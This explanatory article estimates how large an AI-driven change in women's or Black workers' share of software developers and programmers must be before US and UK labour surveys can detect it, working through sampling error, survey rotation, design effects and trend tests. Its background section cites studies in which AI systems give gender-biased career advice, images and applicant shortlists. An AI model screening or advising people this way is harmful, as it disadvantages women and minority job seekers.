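# How large an AI-driven change in an occupation's gender or racial makeup must be before surveys can detect it

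## The question and the surveys used to answer it

Governments estimate the gender and racial makeup of occupations from household surveys. In the United States the usual source is the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly survey also used to calculate the unemployment rate. Its yearly averages appear in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*, which lists 2,254,000 software developers in 2025, 20.3% of them women. AI systems learn from text and pictures in which imbalances like this one are common, and people now use these systems to get career advice, write job postings and sort applicants. AI might therefore change who works in an occupation. If it lowered women's share of software developers by one percentage point over five years, from 20.3% to 19.3%, could the survey detect the change?

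At the occupation's present size, one percentage point is about 22,500 women, or 4,500 a year. That is a lot of people, but a change of this size is hard to detect in a survey that reaches only a few hundred developers a month.

### The suspected feedback loop

The worry is a feedback loop in which an occupation's makeup shapes the data that AI systems learn from, their outputs influence who enters the occupation or gets hired into it, and the altered makeup then shapes the data for later systems. *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes* (2026) describes the first half of this loop, in which models that learn from data reflecting existing inequalities may reproduce and even amplify them. The outputs could influence people through images, text and career advice. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared four generations of image generators and found that average gender bias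 had partly fallen, while the results had come to depend more on how the user words the request. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), students who wrote with an assistant set up to be biased recommended gender-typical occupations more often than other students did. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) argues that slight steering in career advice, repeated over millions of conversations, could shift which terms of employment people pursue. Advertising may also have an effect before anyone applies. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Facebook's algorithm mainly showed "typically female professions" to women (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, CNN). A French regulator also found discrimination in Facebook's job ads, a finding that Facebook's owner, Meta, disputes (Digital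 Watch, *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*). AI can also affect how applicants are screened. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) had language models shortlist candidates and found that a posting's mention of coding or hardware skills lowered the chance that the model recommended a woman.

This evidence concerns outputs and people's immediate reactions to them. Using it to draw a conclusion about two million developers involves three claims, which are easy to confuse with one another and need increasingly strong evidence.

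The most modest claim is that women's share of an occupation changed. Two survey estimates some years apart can support it if the difference between them is too large to be due to chance. The claim that AI changed the share is harder to support, because the share may already have been changing, and layoffs or a shift in who studies computing could also change it. Beech (2026) concludes in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, a brief for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, that existing federal data cannot yet settle whether AI is driving changes in the US labor market, let alone in the makeup of one occupation.

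The most demanding claim is that the loop closed, meaning that an occupation's new makeup changed the data behind later AI systems and, through the data, their outputs. Proving it would require measuring the change in the workforce, finding its trace in training data, and showing that the outputs changed as a result. A year-to-year rise in stereotyped outputs would not be enough, because it could happen while every occupation's makeup stayed the same. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) continued the training of language models on model-written biographies in four different set-ups. In each one, with no labor market involved, the association between gender and occupation grew stronger before the usual signs of deteriorating text appeared.

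### Changes within and between occupations

Women's share of computing jobs can also fall without any occupation becoming more male. In 2025 the United States had 569,000 computer systems analysts, 44.0% of whom were women. Women held 25.1% of analyst and software developer jobs combined. If AI halved the number of analysts and the gender mix of each occupation stayed the same, women's share of the combined group would fall by about two points, to 23.0%, because the occupation with the higher share of women had shrunk.

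A standard piece of arithmetic separates the two effects. Write $s_i$ for women's share in occupation $i$, and $w_i$ for that occupation's share of all jobs in the group. The change in women's share of the whole group is then

$$\Delta S = \sum_i \bar{w}_i\,\Delta s_i + \sum_i \bar{s}_i\,\Delta w_i$$

where a bar marks the average of the before and after values. The sum with $\Delta s_i$ is the within-occupation change, and the sum with $\Delta w_i$ is the between-occupation change. The question about software developers concerns $\Delta s_i$ for a single occupation. Between-occupation change may well turn out to matter more for women's employment as a whole, but someone who finds it has not found that developers became more male.

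### How large a change must be to stand out from chance

An occupation's *workforce share* is the percentage of everyone working in it who belong to a given group, here women. Its *intake share* is the same percentage among people newly entering it. Advice, advertising and screening affect the intake share first. The workforce share follows slowly because it includes people who entered over previous decades. The workforce share may also have a *secular trend*, a long-run change that would have continued without AI. If women's share had been rising by 0.3 points a year, five years with no change in the published figure would leave it 1.5 points below the trend.

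Survey estimates also vary by chance. If exactly 20% of an occupation's workers are women and a pollster picks 1,000 of the workers at random, the sample will rarely contain exactly 200 women; it might contain 189, or 214. The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate like this and the true value. For a simple random sample it equals $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the true share and $n$ is the number of people in the sample. Here it is about 1.3 percentage points. About two-thirds of such samples will give an estimate within one standard error of the true share, and 95% will give one within 1.96 standard errors.

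(The standard error covers only the luck of the draw. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Understanding Standard Errors (SEs) and Confidence Intervals* lists other errors that it leaves out, among them people the survey never reaches, wrong answers and processing mistakes.)

Measuring a change takes two polls, and both have errors. The standard error of the difference between them is

$$SE_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2 - 2\,\text{Cov}}$$

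The covariance term, Cov, matters when the two samples include some of the same people. CPS interviewers return to the same households over 16 months, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics treats two CPS samples as independent only if they are at least 17 months apart. A comparison across five years can therefore omit the term. For two separate polls of 1,000 workers, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 percentage points.

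The true change must be larger than 1.96 standard errors of the difference before the pollster can expect to find it. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, which looks for a change in either direction, a difference counts as real when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If nothing has changed, chance alone will produce a gap that large one time in twenty. If the true change were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed difference would fall below the threshold about half the time, and the pollster would miss the change.

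*Statistical power* is the probability that a test detects a change of a stated size when the change is real, so in this case the power is 50%. Researchers conventionally ask for 80%. An estimate with a normal, bell-shaped distribution falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value 20% of the time. The true change therefore has to lie 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold:

$$\text{minimum detectable change} = (1.96 + 0.84) \times SE_{\text{diff}} = 2.8 \times SE_{\text{diff}}$$

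The *minimum detectable change* is thus the smallest true change that a two-sided test at the 5% level would detect with 80% power. If the two estimates are independent and equally precise, it works out at about four times the standard error of either one. (The Bureau of Labor Statistics generally works at the 90% confidence level, which swaps 1.96 for 1.645 and brings the multiplier down to about 2.5, at the price of twice as many false alarms.)

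For the two polls of 1,000 people, the rule gives a minimum detectable change of five percentage points. The pollster would detect a fall from 20% to 15% about four times in five, but a fall from 20% to 19% less than one time in ten. To lower the minimum to one point, each poll would need about 25,000 people, all from the same occupation.

### The surveys

Tracking an occupation's gender or racial makeup requires a source that records both occupation and demographics. This leaves household surveys, because payroll sources mostly lack at least one of the two. Beech points out that the monthly US payroll survey contains neither, while the Census Bureau's linked records of workers and employers have demographics and industry but no occupation.

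Every month, Census Bureau interviewers conduct the CPS by contacting about 60,000 households, by telephone or in person, and asking about work during the week that includes the 12th. Each household is in the sample for four months, out for eight and back in for four more, according to the Census Bureau's *Methodology*. One person generally answers for the whole household, so a spouse or parent may well describe a developer's job. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026), the sample is as large as it was in 1981, although the population it represents has grown by 61%, and the response rate has fallen over the last 15 years from the low 90s to the upper 60s. The report adds that one respondent now represents about 3,500 people, up from 2,100 twenty years ago. At that ratio, a month's sample includes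 about 640 software developers, about 130 of them women. The 2025 averages cover only eleven months because a government shutdown prevented the October survey, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

The American Community Survey (ACS) is far larger and reports once a year. According to a Census Bureau filing, it samples about 298,000 addresses a month, including Puerto Rico, or about 3.6 million a year. Households answer online or by mail, and field staff then visit or call a sample of those that did not reply (Census Bureau, 2025). The shutdown affected this survey too, and the Census Bureau's *Sample Size* records a smaller sample and fewer interviews for 2025. The two surveys can also give different shares for the same occupation. Data USA's *Software developers*, a page on a site that republishes ACS and other official data, puts women at 18.6% of the occupation in 2024, while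 the CPS puts them at 20.3% in 2025. Comparing those figures would show a rise of 1.7 points in a year that could come from the switch between surveys, so a comparison over time has to use a single survey.

Britain's counterpart to the CPS is the Labour Force Survey, in which interviewers question each household five times at three-month intervals. According to the Office for National Statistics, they reached 68,845 people in 31,438 households in January to March 2026, a response rate of 25.5%, and 36.6% of the answers came from another household member on the person's behalf. From October 2023 to February 2024, the office suspended labor market publications based on the survey because of quality problems. The statistics then lost their accredited status. Response numbers have largely recovered since, but the office still urges caution with detailed estimates, which include women's share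 of a single occupation.

The ten-yearly census aims to count everyone. However, the Census Bureau's *About Occupation* explains that the US census asked about occupation on a long form sent only to a sample of households, and that the ACS took over the question after the 2000 census. The US census is therefore useful for long historical series but not for measuring AI's effects.

Respondents to the US surveys describe their job in their own words, and the Census Bureau turns the description into an *occupation code*, one of 569 categories. For the ACS, software first tries to assign a code using dictionaries, fixed rules and a statistical model that predicts the most likely one. If it fails to assign both an industry and an occupation, clerks in Jeffersonville, Indiana, look the job up in an index of more than 33,000 titles. The Census Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about Industry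 and Occupation* gives a total of over two million written answers a year. Clerks coded every ACS case until 2012, and about 70% of cases have gone to them since, according to Census Bureau slides on the site of the National Academies. IPUMS's *Industry, Occupation, and Class of Worker* reports that software coded 56% of the occupation entries in the 2000 census.

The coding process uses the person's age, education and sex as well as their written answer, so the code for a vague job description depends partly on whether a man or a woman does the job. Someone who writes only that they build websites could plausibly be counted among software developers (20.3% women in the 2025 CPS), web developers (36.8%) or web and digital interface designers (57.0%).

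## How sampling error limits what a survey can see in one occupation

The smallest change a survey can detect in an occupation depends mainly on how many of the occupation's workers it reaches. Computer programmers are a much smaller occupation than software developers, and the CPS reaches only about 110 of them a month, compared with 640 developers. The 2025 averages, published in the same file as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date*, list 381,000 programmers, 18.5% of them women. Black workers make up 6.6% of the programmers and 5.4% of the developers.

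### How many separate people a year of interviews contains

Interviewing 640 developers a month for a year would produce about 7,700 interviews but cover far fewer people, because the CPS interviews the same households repeatedly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey* explains that each month's sample consists of eight panels, and that the households in a panel enter the survey in the same month, are interviewed for four months, left out for eight, and interviewed for four more. Repeat interviews add very little information about women's share of an occupation, because a woman who was developing software in January is very likely to be doing so in February. They are more informative about the unemployment rate, since people lose and find jobs.

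The number of separate people follows from the rotation. In a calendar year, interviewers contact 27 different panels: 21 of them four times each, and the other six once, twice or three times because their turn began or ended outside the year. If $m_i$ is the number of months in which panel $i$ takes part, and nobody changes job or moves, the year's average is as precise as one based on

$$\frac{\left(\sum m_i\right)^2}{\sum m_i^2} = \frac{96^2}{364} \approx 25.3$$

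panels that each took part once. A month has eight panels, so a whole year is worth about 3.2 independent months. (The true figure is a little higher, since some people do change jobs, and a family that moves out makes room for another one at the same address.)

For a three-month average, the same arithmetic gives 1.29 independent months, so the quarterly standard error should be 0.88 times the monthly one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Calculating Approximate Standard Errors and Confidence Intervals for Current Population Survey Estimates* (2018) gives a factor of 0.86 for quarterly averages of Black employment, also a fairly stable trait. The rotation therefore explains nearly all of the official factor.

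### The detection limits for developers and programmers

With 3.2 independent months, a year of the CPS is worth about 2,040 separate developers and 345 programmers. The standard error of women's share of developers is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.203 \times 0.797}{2{,}040}} \approx 0.0089$$

or about 0.9 percentage points. For two years with no households in common, the minimum detectable change is about four times as large, or 3.5 points. The table gives the same calculation for all four shares, with two columns that allow for a less efficient sample.

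| Share, 2025 | Standard error, one year | Minimum detectable change | With design effect 1.5 | With design effect 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, developers (20.3%) | 0.9 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Women, programmers (18.5%) | 2.1 | 8.3 | 10.1 | 11.7 |
| Black workers, developers (5.4%) | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Black workers, programmers (6.6%) | 1.3 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 7.5 |

*All figures are in percentage points.*

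A change of 3.5 percentage points in women's share of developers equals nearly 80,000 women, or one in six of the women now in the occupation. If their share fell by one point, from 20.3% to 19.3%, the CPS would show a statistically significant difference only about one time in eight. Lowering the minimum detectable change to one point would require about twelve times the present sample, or roughly 750,000 households a month.

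The limits for Black workers are lower in percentage points because the standard error shrinks as a share approaches zero, but they are higher relative to the size of the group. For developers, two points is more than a third of the Black workers in the occupation. The table also assumes equal standard errors in both years, which is a poor approximation when the share is small. If the second year's error changes with the share, the minimum detectable change for Black programmers is a fall of about 4.4 points or a rise of about 6.3. Two-thirds of Black programmers could therefore leave the occupation before the survey had an 80% chance of detecting the change.

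All this applies to years far enough apart to have no households in common. Consecutive years share many households, and for a perfectly stable trait their averages have a correlation of about 0.5. A sample that happens to include too many women in one year will probably include too many in the next, so the error partly cancels out, and the smallest detectable change for developers falls to about 2.4 points. But a change that large in a single year would be extraordinary. Averages two years apart have almost no overlap, and those three years apart have none. The Bureau of Labor Statistics began publishing standard errors in its database with the January 2026 figures, but it warns against using them to test changes over the month, quarter or year, because they leave out the correlation between overlapping samples.

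### What clustering and weighting add

The CPS is a clustered sample, but the calculation so far treats it as a simple random sample of workers. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Source of the Data and Accuracy of the Estimates*, a technical statement for the August 2022 survey, the bureau divided the country into 1,987 areas, sorted them into 852 groups and drew one area from each group. Addresses come only from the selected areas, and an interview covers everyone in the household. Neighbors and relatives tend to resemble one another, so a clustered sample usually gives less precise estimates than a simple random sample of the same number of people.

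Statisticians measure the loss of precision with the *design effect*, the variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have in a simple random sample of the same size. The standard error grows with the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 1.5 adds 22% to the standard error and to the minimum detectable change, and a design effect of 2 adds 41%. Both design effects are illustrative values for developers and programmers, not official ones.

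Clustering probably matters more for race than for gender. Members of a household usually share a race, so a second developer in the same household adds less information about racial makeup. Two developers who live together as a couple are more often a man and a woman, so including both doesn't make the estimate of women's share less precise and may make it more precise.

Weighting also makes estimates less precise. Before adjustment, the August 2022 survey covered only 57% of the Black men aged 25 to 34 who should have been in it, against 87% of white men of the same age. The Census Bureau corrects for this by giving more weight to the people it did reach, so a Black man in that age group counts for about 1.75 times as many people as he would under full coverage. An estimate that depends on a few heavily weighted people varies more by chance. This matters for software developers because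 36% of them are between 25 and 34. The correction also assumes that the men whom interviewers missed resemble those they reached in everything other than age, race, sex, Hispanic origin and state of residence. If Black men who write software are easier to reach than other Black men of their age, the published share will be too high, and the standard error will not include that bias.

### The official formula and its limits

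An analyst who doesn't want to guess a design effect can try the formula in the agency's 2018 guide. For a percentage $p$ of a base of $y$ people, the Bureau of Labor Statistics gives

$$SE(p;y;f) = f\sqrt{\frac{\alpha + \beta y}{y}\;p\,(100-p)}$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from a table that lists one pair for each kind of estimate, and $f$ is a factor that converts a monthly error into the error of a quarterly average, a yearly average or a change over time. The base is in people, not thousands. To find the standard error of a yearly average, the user averages the monthly percentages and bases, calculates the standard error as if for a single month, and multiplies it by the yearly factor from the same row of the table. For a perfectly stable trait, the rotation implies a yearly factor of about 0.56.

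If $\beta$ in the formula were zero, $\alpha$ would be the number of people each respondent represents multiplied by the design effect. With $\alpha = 3{,}500$, the monthly standard error for women's share of developers is 1.6 points, and multiplying it by 0.56 gives 0.9 points, as before.

In the guide's own example, 17.3% of 156 million employed people work part-time in a given month, and the formula gives a standard error of 0.12 percentage points. The formula works well there because the Census Bureau fits $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to groups of estimates whose variance it has calculated directly. It calculates the variance by *replication*, recalculating an estimate many times with altered weights to see how much the result moves. The fitted curve saves the bureau from publishing a separate error for every figure a user might want, but it is reliable only for estimates like those used to fit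 it.

A single occupation can lie far outside that range. Under the guide's instructions, users choose the parameters for the percentage's numerator, so someone studying Black software developers would naturally use the row for Black employment, with $\alpha = -592.49$ and $\beta = 0.00000816$. For a base of 2,254,000 people, $\alpha + \beta y$ is about −574, which makes the variance negative and the standard error undefined. With these parameters, the result is positive only when the base exceeds about 72.6 million people, which is more than the 71.3 million employed in all management, professional and related occupations in the United States.

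A negative variance is at least an obvious error, but other rows can produce a wrong standard error that looks plausible. The guide's parameters for unemployed men, $\alpha = 1050.17$ and $\beta = 0.00000883$, would give women's share of developers a monthly standard error of 0.88 points, little more than half of what even a simple random sample of 640 people would have. That row is wrong for this purpose, but nothing in the output shows it. The parameter tables follow those in the monthly jobs release, which has no row for software developers.

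The parameters in the 2018 guide are also old. They reflect the population and sample of 2015, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics last updated its tables in October 2023, according to its *Reliability of Current Population Survey estimates*. For one occupation, replication on the individual survey records is the better method because it accounts for clustering, weights and repeated interviews together. Where that is impossible, the simple calculation with a stated design effect is cruder but harder to misuse.

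### Small occupations

The 2025 table gives no percentages for occupations with fewer than 50,000 workers, including actuaries (32,000) and economists (34,000). In 2018 the guide put the usual threshold for yearly averages at 35,000. For a single month's records, the U.S. Census Bureau warns that summary measures are probably not useful for groups smaller than 75,000.

Statisticians are just numerous enough to have their own row in the survey's tables. The survey reaches about 14 of them a month and estimates that there are 50,000 in total, of whom 32.8% are women. The standard error of that share is about seven percentage points and the minimum detectable change is about 28, so the survey would probably not detect a fall in women's share from a third to a fifth.

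Some of the published percentages show the problem without any calculation. The table lists women as 0.0% of 121,000 brickmasons, blockmasons and stonemasons, and 100.0% of 113,000 skincare specialists. Over the year the CPS reaches perhaps 117 different masons. If one mason in a hundred were a woman, a random sample of that size would contain no women about 30% of the time. The usual standard error formula also fails here, because it gives zero when $p$ is zero, wrongly implying no sampling error. With no women among 117 people, the true share could still be as high as about 2.5%.

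A published percentage isn't necessarily precise enough to measure change. A statistical office can reasonably publish a figure with a standard error of seven points, which is enough to show that most statisticians are men and most receptionists are women. Measuring a change in those percentages requires much more precision.

### The American Community Survey

The ACS has much less sampling error because its sample is larger. One year's public file of individual records covers about 1% of the population, which would include about 22,500 developers and 3,800 programmers. That is eleven times the effective number in a year of the CPS. The ACS also draws new addresses each year, so consecutive years are practically independent and need no correction for rotation.

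For a simple random sample of 22,500 people, the standard error of women's share of developers would be 0.27 points, and the minimum detectable change 1.1 points. But the ACS has clustering and unequal weights too. The Census Bureau offers two ways to allow for them. One is a *design factor*, the square root of the design effect, by which the user multiplies the simple standard error. The other is a set of 80 replicate weights for every person in the file. The user calculates the share once with the main weights, then again with each of the 80 alternatives, and combines the results:

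$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{4}{80}\sum_{r=1}^{80}\left(\hat p_r - \hat p\right)^2}$$

where $\hat p$ is the main estimate and $\hat p_r$ the estimate with the $r$-th set of weights. This is preferable for serious work, since it produces an error specific to the occupation and the group.

A design factor of 1.3 seems prudent for planning. It raises the standard error for developers to about 0.35 points and the minimum detectable change to about 1.4 points. For programmers, the minimum would be about 3.2 points. For the Black share, the minimum would be about 0.8 points among developers and 2.1 points among programmers.

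Published margins of error provide a rough check on the planning figure for developers, which amounts to a sample of one worker in 170. In the 2024 table for Alaska, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Occupation by Sex for the Civilian Employed Population 16 Years and Over* (2026) puts women at 19.3% of 43,150 workers in production, transportation and material moving, give or take 3.2 points at the 90% confidence level. A simple random sample would need about 410 people, or one worker in 105, to be equally precise. For the three smaller groups within that total, the ratio ranges from one in 82 to one in 136. The planning figure therefore assumes a smaller sample than the Alaskan margins suggest. Some caution is justified because sampling rates vary by area and Alaska may not resemble the places where developers live.

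Even the ACS would often fail to detect the fall from 20.3% to 19.3%. With a standard error of 0.35 points in each year, comparing two years of data would show a significant difference only slightly more than half the time. That's much better than one time in eight, but an analyst who found no significant change would still have learned little about whether a one-point fall had happened.

The choice of ACS table also affects what can be detected. Census Reporter's *Table B24010*, which covers occupation by sex, combines software developers and programmers into one category, while *Table B24123* lists them separately. The combined category has a smaller sampling error, but it could hide a fall among programmers because six in seven of its members are developers.

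### Averaging several years together

The usual remedy for a small sample is to pool several years, which works better in the ACS than in the CPS. Three years of the ACS contain three times as many separate people as one year, so the standard error falls by 42%. For developers, the minimum detectable change between two three-year averages would be about 0.8 points, so pooling would make a one-point change detectable.

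Many of the interviews added by pooling more years of the CPS are with people who have already taken part. A household that enters in January finishes in April of the next year, and a three-year average may include all eight of its interviews. Three years of the CPS are therefore worth about 5.5 independent months, rather than the 9.5 or so expected from tripling the one-year figure of 3.2. The standard error falls by only 24%, and the minimum detectable change for developers falls from 3.5 points to 2.7. Five years would lower it to about 2.2.

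Pooling also blurs the timing. Suppose women's share of developers falls steadily from 2025 to 2030. Comparing those two years captures five years of decline. Comparing the 2025–2027 average with the 2028–2030 average captures only three, because the midpoints of those periods are three years apart. In the CPS, the single-year comparison would reliably detect a fall of about 0.7 points a year, while the pooled comparison would need a fall of 0.8 or 0.9 points a year, even though its estimates are more precise. In the ACS, the two comparisons can detect declines of almost the same size.

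Pooling years of data has the clearest advantage when a change happens quickly and then stops, with several stable years before and after it. Nobody knows in advance whether an effect of AI would follow that pattern. The number of years of data needed for a gradual trend is a separate calculation, which depends on more than the two end points. Pooling also delays results, because an average for 2028–2030 cannot appear before the 2030 data do. By then, the AI systems that influenced the earliest entrants in the pool would be obsolete.

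### The CPS has been losing precision

These limits were lower in the past, because the sample has not grown with the population and fewer households now respond. Each respondent represented 2,100 people twenty years ago and represents 3,500 today, which has raised every standard error by 29%. With the same number of developers as today, the minimum detectable change in women's share would have been about 2.7 percentage points twenty years ago, instead of 3.5.

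The Bureau of Labor Statistics told Congress in its 2026 report that twenty years ago, a change of 0.18 points in the unemployment rate from one month to the next was statistically significant. Establishing a change of that size now takes two months of data. The Bureau also reported that a net change of fewer than 50 responses can move the unemployment rate by 0.1 points. Even fewer responses can shift the figures for a single occupation. If a month's sample includes 640 developers, replacing six or seven women with men lowers women's share by about one percentage point.

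Fewer responses do not necessarily make the estimates wrong on average. GAO's *Federal Statistics* (2026), a report by the congressional watchdog, found that the Bureau of Labor Statistics met its precision goals for the jobs report from 2020 to 2025, although it relaxed one of them during the pandemic. According to GAO, studies by agency staff found that lower response rates had a limited effect on the accuracy of the household survey. That is reassuring about the headline figures, but estimates for one occupation could still be biased. A bias distorts the measured change between two years only if the bias itself changes, because a constant bias cancels out when an analyst subtracts one year from the other. If response fell by 5% among male developers and stayed the same among female developers, women's share would appear to rise by about 0.8 points with no change in the workforce. Weighting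 to population totals would not remove that error if the difference in response were peculiar to developers.

The shutdown that prevented the October 2025 survey caused a more abrupt loss of precision. Households continued to rotate through the sample on schedule, so in November a quarter of them were taking part for the first time, twice the usual share. The response rate that month was 64.0%, the lowest in the series, compared with an average of 68.4% over the previous twelve months. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates that lower response raised the standard error of the unemployment rate by 4%, and a change in the weighting raised it by 6%. Comparing November with September instead of October added a further 12%. Together, these effects raised the change needed for significance at the 90% level from 0.21 percentage points in September to 0.26.

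The missing October data has little effect on the precision of the 2025 estimate of women's share of an occupation. Every panel due for an October interview also took part in at least one other month of 2025, so the number of independent months falls only from 3.17 to 3.12, and the standard error rises by less than 1%. The more important problem is that the 2025 average omits a month that other years include, so the agency does not regard it as strictly comparable with them. If an occupation hires many graduates in the fall, leaving out October could by itself shift the average slightly.

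The agency hopes to slow the loss of respondents by letting households answer online, which GAO reports is due to start in 2027 if funding allows. It also proposes to test the online version on a separate sample, with a goal of 40,000 eligible households, and later add that sample to the official survey. If all of those households stayed, the smallest detectable change in women's share of developers would return to about 2.7 percentage points, roughly what it would have been twenty years ago.

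*ONS admits fresh error impacting upcoming UK jobs data* (Alliance News, 2026) reported that the Office for National Statistics assigned interviewers to the wrong survey in May and early June 2026. As a result, Britain's Labour Force Survey completed about 1,200 fewer household interviews than in the previous period, a drop of around 19%. That percentage implies a base of about 6,300 interviews, a fifth of the 31,438 households the survey reached in the first quarter. The survey interviews each household five times, at three-month intervals, so the 19% probably refers to households at one of those five stages. Measured against the whole quarter, the loss would be closer to 4% and would raise standard errors by about 2%.

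The office said it would replace the missing data with estimated values. This keeps the totals usable, but the estimates add no new information about who works in an occupation, because they come from other people's answers. An analyst who counted the filled-in households as real interviews would get too small a standard error and could mistake a chance difference for a change in the workforce.

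## Telling a new shift from an existing trend

To separate an effect of AI from an existing trend, an analyst has to estimate what a group's share of the occupation would have been had the trend continued, then compare that with its actual share. Both shares are estimated from yearly survey figures with errors of a percentage point or two, and it takes many years of such figures to estimate a trend precisely.

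### Women's share of programmers since 2000

Computer programmers make a good test case because comparable tables cover 26 years. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time* table for women counts those who work full time as programmers for an employer, and the Bureau's matching table counts the men. Both leave out part-timers and the self-employed. Between 2000 and 2025 the number of women fell from 181,000 to 67,000, a drop of 63%, while the number of men fell by 44%, from 508,000 to 285,000. Dividing one table by the other gives women's share:

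| 2000 | 2004 | 2007 | 2009 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26.3% | 28.1% | 25.6% | 21.1% | 24.2% | 19.2% | 20.7% | 25.7% | 21.1% | 21.8% | 19.0% |

The share averaged 26.1% from 2000 to 2007 and 21.2% from 2010 to 2025. With that many years in each average, the five-point gap is far too large to be sampling error, though changes in the survey's occupation codes may explain part of it. Most of the drop came in 2008 and 2009, long before anyone used a language model to write code.

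Since then the figures have mainly fluctuated. The largest jump came in 2016, when women's share rose by five points in a year, but it lost almost all of that gain in 2017. The share rose in 2016 mainly because the estimated number of men fell by 57,000, while the estimate for women rose by only 11,000. The estimate for men recovered by 33,000 the next year.

Sampling error alone could explain a jump like that. The yearly shares from 2010 to 2025 have a standard deviation of 1.8 points. These tables come from the CPS earnings questions, which interviewers ask only in a household's fourth and eighth months in the sample, so a year of data includes each person once and is equivalent to three independent months of the full sample. There were about 409,000 full-time programmers on average. If each respondent represented between 2,100 people (the ratio twenty years ago) and 3,500 (today's ratio),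 the standard error of a yearly share would be between 1.7 and 2.2 points. The observed standard deviation falls within that range, so there is little sign of real movement from year to year. If the true share were constant at 21.2% and the standard error were 1.9 points, there would be about a one in four chance of at least one of the 16 years landing as far from the average as 2016 did.

People do interpret such jumps as real changes. The Institute for Women's Policy Research (IWPR, 2026) reports that women's share of construction managers fell from 10.5% in 2024 to 8.5% in 2025, and concludes that job losses hit women disproportionately. The fall is about 1.6 standard errors if the two samples are independent, and 2.3 if they overlap as much as consecutive CPS years can. That would be moderate evidence of a real change if the occupation had been picked in advance, but the institute's table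 covers eight occupations, which makes it more likely that at least one would show a fall this large by chance. IWPR warns that comparisons are imprecise for occupations with fewer than 50,000 women, but the evidence is weak even for construction management, which has well over that number.

### How long a change of slope takes to detect

An analyst who has a run of yearly figures can fit a straight line to them and ask whether its slope has changed. Suppose that each figure has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The variance of the fitted slope is $\sigma^2$ divided by the sum of squared distances of the years from their midpoint. For $n$ consecutive years this sum is $n(n^2-1)/12$, or nearly $n^3/12$, so

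$$SE_{\text{slope}} \approx \frac{\sigma\sqrt{12}}{n^{1.5}}$$

Doubling the number of years divides the standard error of a trend's slope by 2.8, because the extra years both add data and lengthen the trend line. Doubling the number of observations behind an average divides the average's standard error by only 1.4.

This method comes from atmospheric science. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, calculated how many years of readings it takes to detect trends in ozone or ultraviolet radiation. Their formula is for monthly data and has no $\sqrt{12}$ because the twelve readings in a year partly average out each other's errors. They also require a 90% chance of detection, which raises the multiplier from 2.8 to 3.3.

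Detecting a new trend where the old one was known exactly would take $2.8 \times SE_{\text{slope}}$. But analysts have to estimate the old trend too. If the earlier period is as long as the later one, the difference between the two slopes has a standard error $\sqrt{2}$ times as large. Setting 2.8 of those standard errors equal to a change of slope $\delta$ and solving for the number of years on each side gives

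$$n \approx \left(\frac{2.8\sqrt{24}\;\sigma}{\delta}\right)^{2/3} \approx \left(\frac{13.7\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^{2/3}$$

The uncertainty about the old trend adds about a quarter to the time, because $2^{1/3}$ is 1.26. With the yearly standard errors already worked out for women's share (0.9 points for developers and 2.1 for programmers in the CPS, 0.35 and 0.8 in the ACS), the formula gives these results:

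| Occupation and change of slope | CPS, years on each side | ACS, years on each side |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, 0.5 points a year | 8.4 | 4.5 |
| Programmers, 0.5 points a year | 14.9 | 8.0 |
| Developers, 0.2 points a year | 15.5 | 8.3 |
| Programmers, 0.2 points a year | 27.4 | 14.7 |

If women's share of developers began to fall half a point a year faster in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, it would take CPS data through 2031 to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. By then the share would be more than four points below where the earlier trend would have put it. Detecting the same change among programmers would take until 2037, and detecting a change of 0.2 points a year among them would take until 2050. With the ACS, data through 2027 would be enough to detect the half-point change among developers.

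A larger sample helps less than one might hope. The time depends on $\sigma$ to the power two-thirds, and $\sigma$ itself shrinks only with the square root of the sample, so doubling the number of households shortens the wait by about a fifth. With the standard errors used here, the ACS has between six and seven times the effective sample of the CPS and cuts the time by a little under half. (The comparison slightly flatters the CPS, because the ACS figures include a design factor of 1.3 and the CPS figures treat its sample as a simple random one. A design effect of 2 would add another 26% to the CPS times.)

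Four years of figures are too few to establish a trend in women's share of programmers. The estimated share fell from 21.8% in 2022 to 19.0% in 2025, while AI coding tools were spreading, and a line fitted to the four annual figures slopes down by 0.8 points a year. The standard error of that slope is about 1.0 points a year, so the figures are compatible with a steep fall, no change or a slight rise.

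### Errors that carry over from year to year

The formula assumes that errors in different years are unrelated. Positive *autocorrelation*, a tendency for a high figure to follow another high figure, breaks this assumption and makes trends harder to detect, because a few years of related errors can look like a slope. Weatherhead and colleagues use a model in which each error is a fraction $\phi$ of the previous one plus a fresh random part. The standard error of the slope then grows by approximately

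$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\phi}{1-\phi}}$$

and the required number of years by the cube root of the same fraction. With $\phi = 0.5$ the standard error is 1.73 times as large and the time 1.44 times as long. In one of their examples, a trend of 5% a decade in data that vary by 10% from month to month takes 16.3 years to detect without autocorrelation and 23.4 years with it. An analyst who ignored it would expect an answer seven years too early, and might also announce a trend that wasn't there.

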